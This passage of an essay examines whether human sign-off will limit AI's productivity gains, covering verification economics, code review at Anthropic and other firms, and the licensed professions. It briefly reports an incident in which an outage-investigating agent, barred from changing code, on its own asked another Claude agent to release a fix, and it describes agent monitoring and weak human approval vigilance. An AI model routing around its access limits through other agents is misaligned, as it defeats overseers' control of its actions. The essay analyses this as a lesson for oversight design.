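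The fall from 180% to 30% is also weak evidence about code review in particular, because the study counts only commits that reached a project's main branch, and most of the extra ones had presumably already passed whatever review the project required. After that, somebody still had to test the software, package it and decide that it was ready for users. Counting releases may also understate the gain, because a monthly release with three times as many new features still counts as one. Chen and Stratton measured review directly, and their simulation to 2031 is better evidence of how much a slow review stage could reduce the overall gain.

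Consumers can also limit what AI achieves. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before early 2025 and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly the same. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time for apps than before. If people lack time, faster sign-off would only add more apps that nobody uses.

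### When checking costs more than making

In February 2026, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu published *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a theory of what happens as AI takes over more kinds of work. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because verification depends on people's time and experience. AI can therefore do a growing amount of work that is too expensive to check.

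They warn that companies will often use such work anyway. Suppose a proper review costs $25 and catches every error, and one item in 100 contains an error that does $10,000 of harm. The average harm is $100 per item, so the review is well worth its cost. But if customers bear four-fifths of the harm, the company saves only $20 by reviewing and does better to skip it. If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would review.

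Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* reports Catalini's view that unverified work builds up hidden risk, much as badly written software builds up future repairs. Catalini expects companies that understand these risks well enough to insure customers against them to profit most. He is sceptical of using AI to check AI, because of shared blind spots.

In the model, the supply of reviewers also shrinks. People learn to check work partly by doing it as juniors, and AI is taking over junior work. Murray points to research, cited by Catalini and colleagues, in which employment among younger workers in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 16%. If that continues, review capacity could decline while the volume of work rises.

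Nobody has calibrated the model with data, so we can't use it to estimate how large the gap will be or when it will matter. Its conclusion depends heavily on humans continuing to do the verification, and doing it slowly. That assumption already fails for mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and it would fail for other work if validated AI checkers became good enough.

### Four expectations

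Demirer, Musolff and Yang draw on the weak-link theory developed by Kremer, Jones, and Aghion and colleagues, which suggests that sign-off will keep AI's impact gradual. Signers read at human speed, take years to train, and often have a legal duty that their employer cannot waive. The rules also change slowly, as the long wait for tech-check-tech in California showed. When a profession speeds up one step, the next slow step becomes the limit.

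Catalini, Hui and Wu give reasons to expect sign-off to decay instead, so that the limit disappears along with the protection. Without anyone deciding to abandon review, reviewers spend a little less time on each item, competitors do the same, and people keep signing, as they did at GMAC and Cigna. Better AI makes this more likely, because people who rarely find errors stop looking for them. According to mvidmar, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found that users approve 97% of an agent's requests for permission, and that human review caught only 13.6% of dangerous actions in an experiment with 1,053 people.

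Osmani expects people to reorganise review. He thinks the scarce thing in software is now a person's confidence that a change is right, and he has AI sort incoming pull requests so that he can focus where it matters. (He has since written for Anthropic about its review process.) Other ways to reorganise review are sampling, delegation to cheaper checkers and machine checks.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, explain why this could happen abruptly. Suppose AI collects data, analyses it and writes a report, and an analyst spends 20 minutes checking each step. If she checks only the finished report, she saves 40 minutes. When AI gets each step right 70% of the time, all three are right in only 34% of cases, and she will have to send most reports back. At 95% per step, all three are right in 86% of cases, and dropping the two earlier checks may well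 be worthwhile. So an organisation could keep its checkpoints for years while AI gradually improves, then drop several at once.

However, the model assumes that checking the final report takes the same effort no matter how many steps AI has done. A report based on the wrong data can be clear and consistent, so the analyst may have to go back to the data to notice the error. That error may have been easy to see only at an earlier checkpoint that looks redundant.

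*The End of Code Review* argues for dropping human sign-off on most code. Where AI makes fewer serious mistakes than the signer, waiting for a signature delays the work and may make it worse. Intercom, a customer-service software company, already lets AI approve 19% of its pull requests. According to Clinton in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Intercom doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. ZURB reports that engineers undo AI-approved changes less often than human-approved ones.

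That comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is. Intercom uses a risk score to decide who reviews a change, so people presumably get the riskier ones. A fair test would randomly assign similar changes to either AI approval alone or AI review followed by human review.

These expectations differ mainly over facts that somebody could measure:

| Expectation | What would have to be true |
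|---|---|
| Sign-off keeps AI's impact gradual | Review time per item falls much more slowly than drafting time, and regulators or customers insist on real review |
| Sign-off decays | The people who decide how much to review don't pay for most escaped errors, and nobody measures the reviews |
| People reorganise sign-off | Samples and machine checks catch about as many serious errors as full reading did, and the rules let signers rely on them |
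| People drop sign-off where AI is safer | AI alone lets through fewer serious errors than AI with a human reviewer, and someone still compensates the people it harms |

More than one can come true. A hospital might keep real review for scans while a lender's staff approve loans unread.

### What AI companies do when no law requires sign-off

AI companies are a useful test because they use AI heavily and the law generally doesn't require a person to approve their code. If they keep human review, it is because they find it useful.

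Anthropic has published the most about its own practice. In *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), the company said that code output per engineer had tripled in a year, that code review was a bottleneck, and that many pull requests were getting a quick skim. Clinton, the company's deputy head of information security, writes that once most developers were running several agents, the team could move only as fast as people could review. O'Reilly quotes an Anthropic product leader who named review as the main constraint.

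Clinton reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code the company merges, and that engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. For Claude Code, the company's programming agent, Claude's share is about 90%. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that changes to the company's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September.

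If each review took half an hour, 2,500 changes would have required 250 people reviewing for five hours a day, and 30,000 would require 3,000 people. Many of the changes may be small or routine, but the company could not have kept up by asking its engineers to read faster.

According to Wang, the Claude Code team changed its process so that Claude tests a change and a second agent reviews it before anyone opens a pull request. Several agents then look for bugs, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A classifier judges the risk and decides whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval. Employees use new features before customers do, and the team can quickly turn off a feature that goes wrong.

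The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved. That person may be the author, in which case nobody independent of the author would sign off. Wang argues that whether a person read the code is a poor guide to what could go wrong with it. The team tracks reverts and incidents, and if these rose, it would conclude that it had saved no human time.

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. The falling share is good evidence that the new process had not caused an obvious collapse in quality, but it does not show that the AI reviewers caused the improvement, because the models writing the code may also have improved. The revert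 figures also exclude faults that nobody has noticed yet.

Clinton says that some entire codebases at Anthropic still require strict human approval, and that people check a sample of the AI's approvals, weighted toward risky ones. New AI reviewers start by posting comments for a person to approve, while the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. Clinton estimates that the automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot site.

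A human reviewer also stopped one unexpected failure at a review gate. The company had an agent that could investigate outages but not change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, on its own initiative, to release a fix. Clinton concluded that the company has to limit what agents can reach, including other agents, and not rely on instructions.

Outsiders have questioned whether it is safe for one model to do so much of the checking. The blogger paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, points out that every AI reviewer in the published process is Claude. In paddo's logs, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. These are one person's changes, and paddo may have sought a second opinion on the most worrying ones, but the rate is high enough that Anthropic should run the same test and publish the result. InfoQ's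 *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team saying that nobody keeps a complete picture of the code in their head, which could matter if something breaks that the agents can't repair.

Anthropic gives its customers more cautious advice. In its training material, it tells them to let AI do the review passes but to require approval from a person responsible for that part of the code.

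Other software companies seem to be further behind. Kerner reports that 45% of respondents to the LeadDev survey named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) describes a survey of 2,590 people at a large multinational software company. Those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests.

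The most overloaded teams may be the most likely to try AI review, so that finding does not prove that it is useless. But the finding fits the earlier point that finding faults does not save time by itself. Anthropic saved time by also letting some changes through without a human reviewer. Developers in Murphy-Hill's survey favoured giving review more resources, making authors do more of the checking, and reserving reviewers' attention for what mattered most.

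A company can also remove the wait for human review for some people but not others. In an interview with InfoQ (2026), Shevchenko describes letting the engineers responsible for a piece of code rely on AI approval for their own changes. If a team has only a few such engineers, they still spend almost all their time reviewing everyone else's changes.

Anthropic's experience best fits the expectation that people will reorganise sign-off, although the company has dropped human approval for some low-risk changes. The evidence doesn't rule out decay in sign-off, because nearly all of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the tools it describes.

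### AI research compared with the licensed professions

Writing code is only part of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that Claude led 26% of all the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from broad instructions while a person supervised.

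Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the tasks measured, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic drew up a list of tasks from about 15,000 examples in its records, then used Claude to study how people did them and to rate its own share of the work. Because Claude rated itself, the exact share it led is doubtful, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as a rating error unless the method changed.

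People supervise very little of this work item by item. Each week the company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work and sends the 50 or so most serious to a person. A separate system checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it checked more than a billion actions and blocked about 0.002% of them. None of this is sign-off in the professional sense, since nobody puts their name to each action.

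Sign-off will therefore probably limit AI research less than it limits the licensed professions. Anthropic called review a bottleneck in March and by October had described a way to avoid much of it, which an American radiologist can't do until the rules change.

Suppose review takes 30% of the work in both fields, which gives each a ceiling of 3.3 under the formula. If an AI company cuts its human review time by 90%, its ceiling rises to about 33, while the profession's stays at 3.3. The company will not get near 33, because other limits will slow it down first, such as the computing power and time it needs to train and test models. Those limits are a better reason to expect slow AI research than the speed at which people can approve code.

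Sign-off will probably last longer as a limit in the professions, but only on work that needs a signature. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash doesn't wait for a doctor to approve the answer, and people without lawyers already file AI-written briefs. Faster AI research also gives the professions better drafting tools before they have more people who can review the drafts. This makes the programmer's problem more common and increases the pressure to sign without reading.

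A government that wanted human approval to slow AI research would have to require it by law and check that the reviews were real. A company making 30,000 changes a day could easily satisfy a rule that required only signatures.
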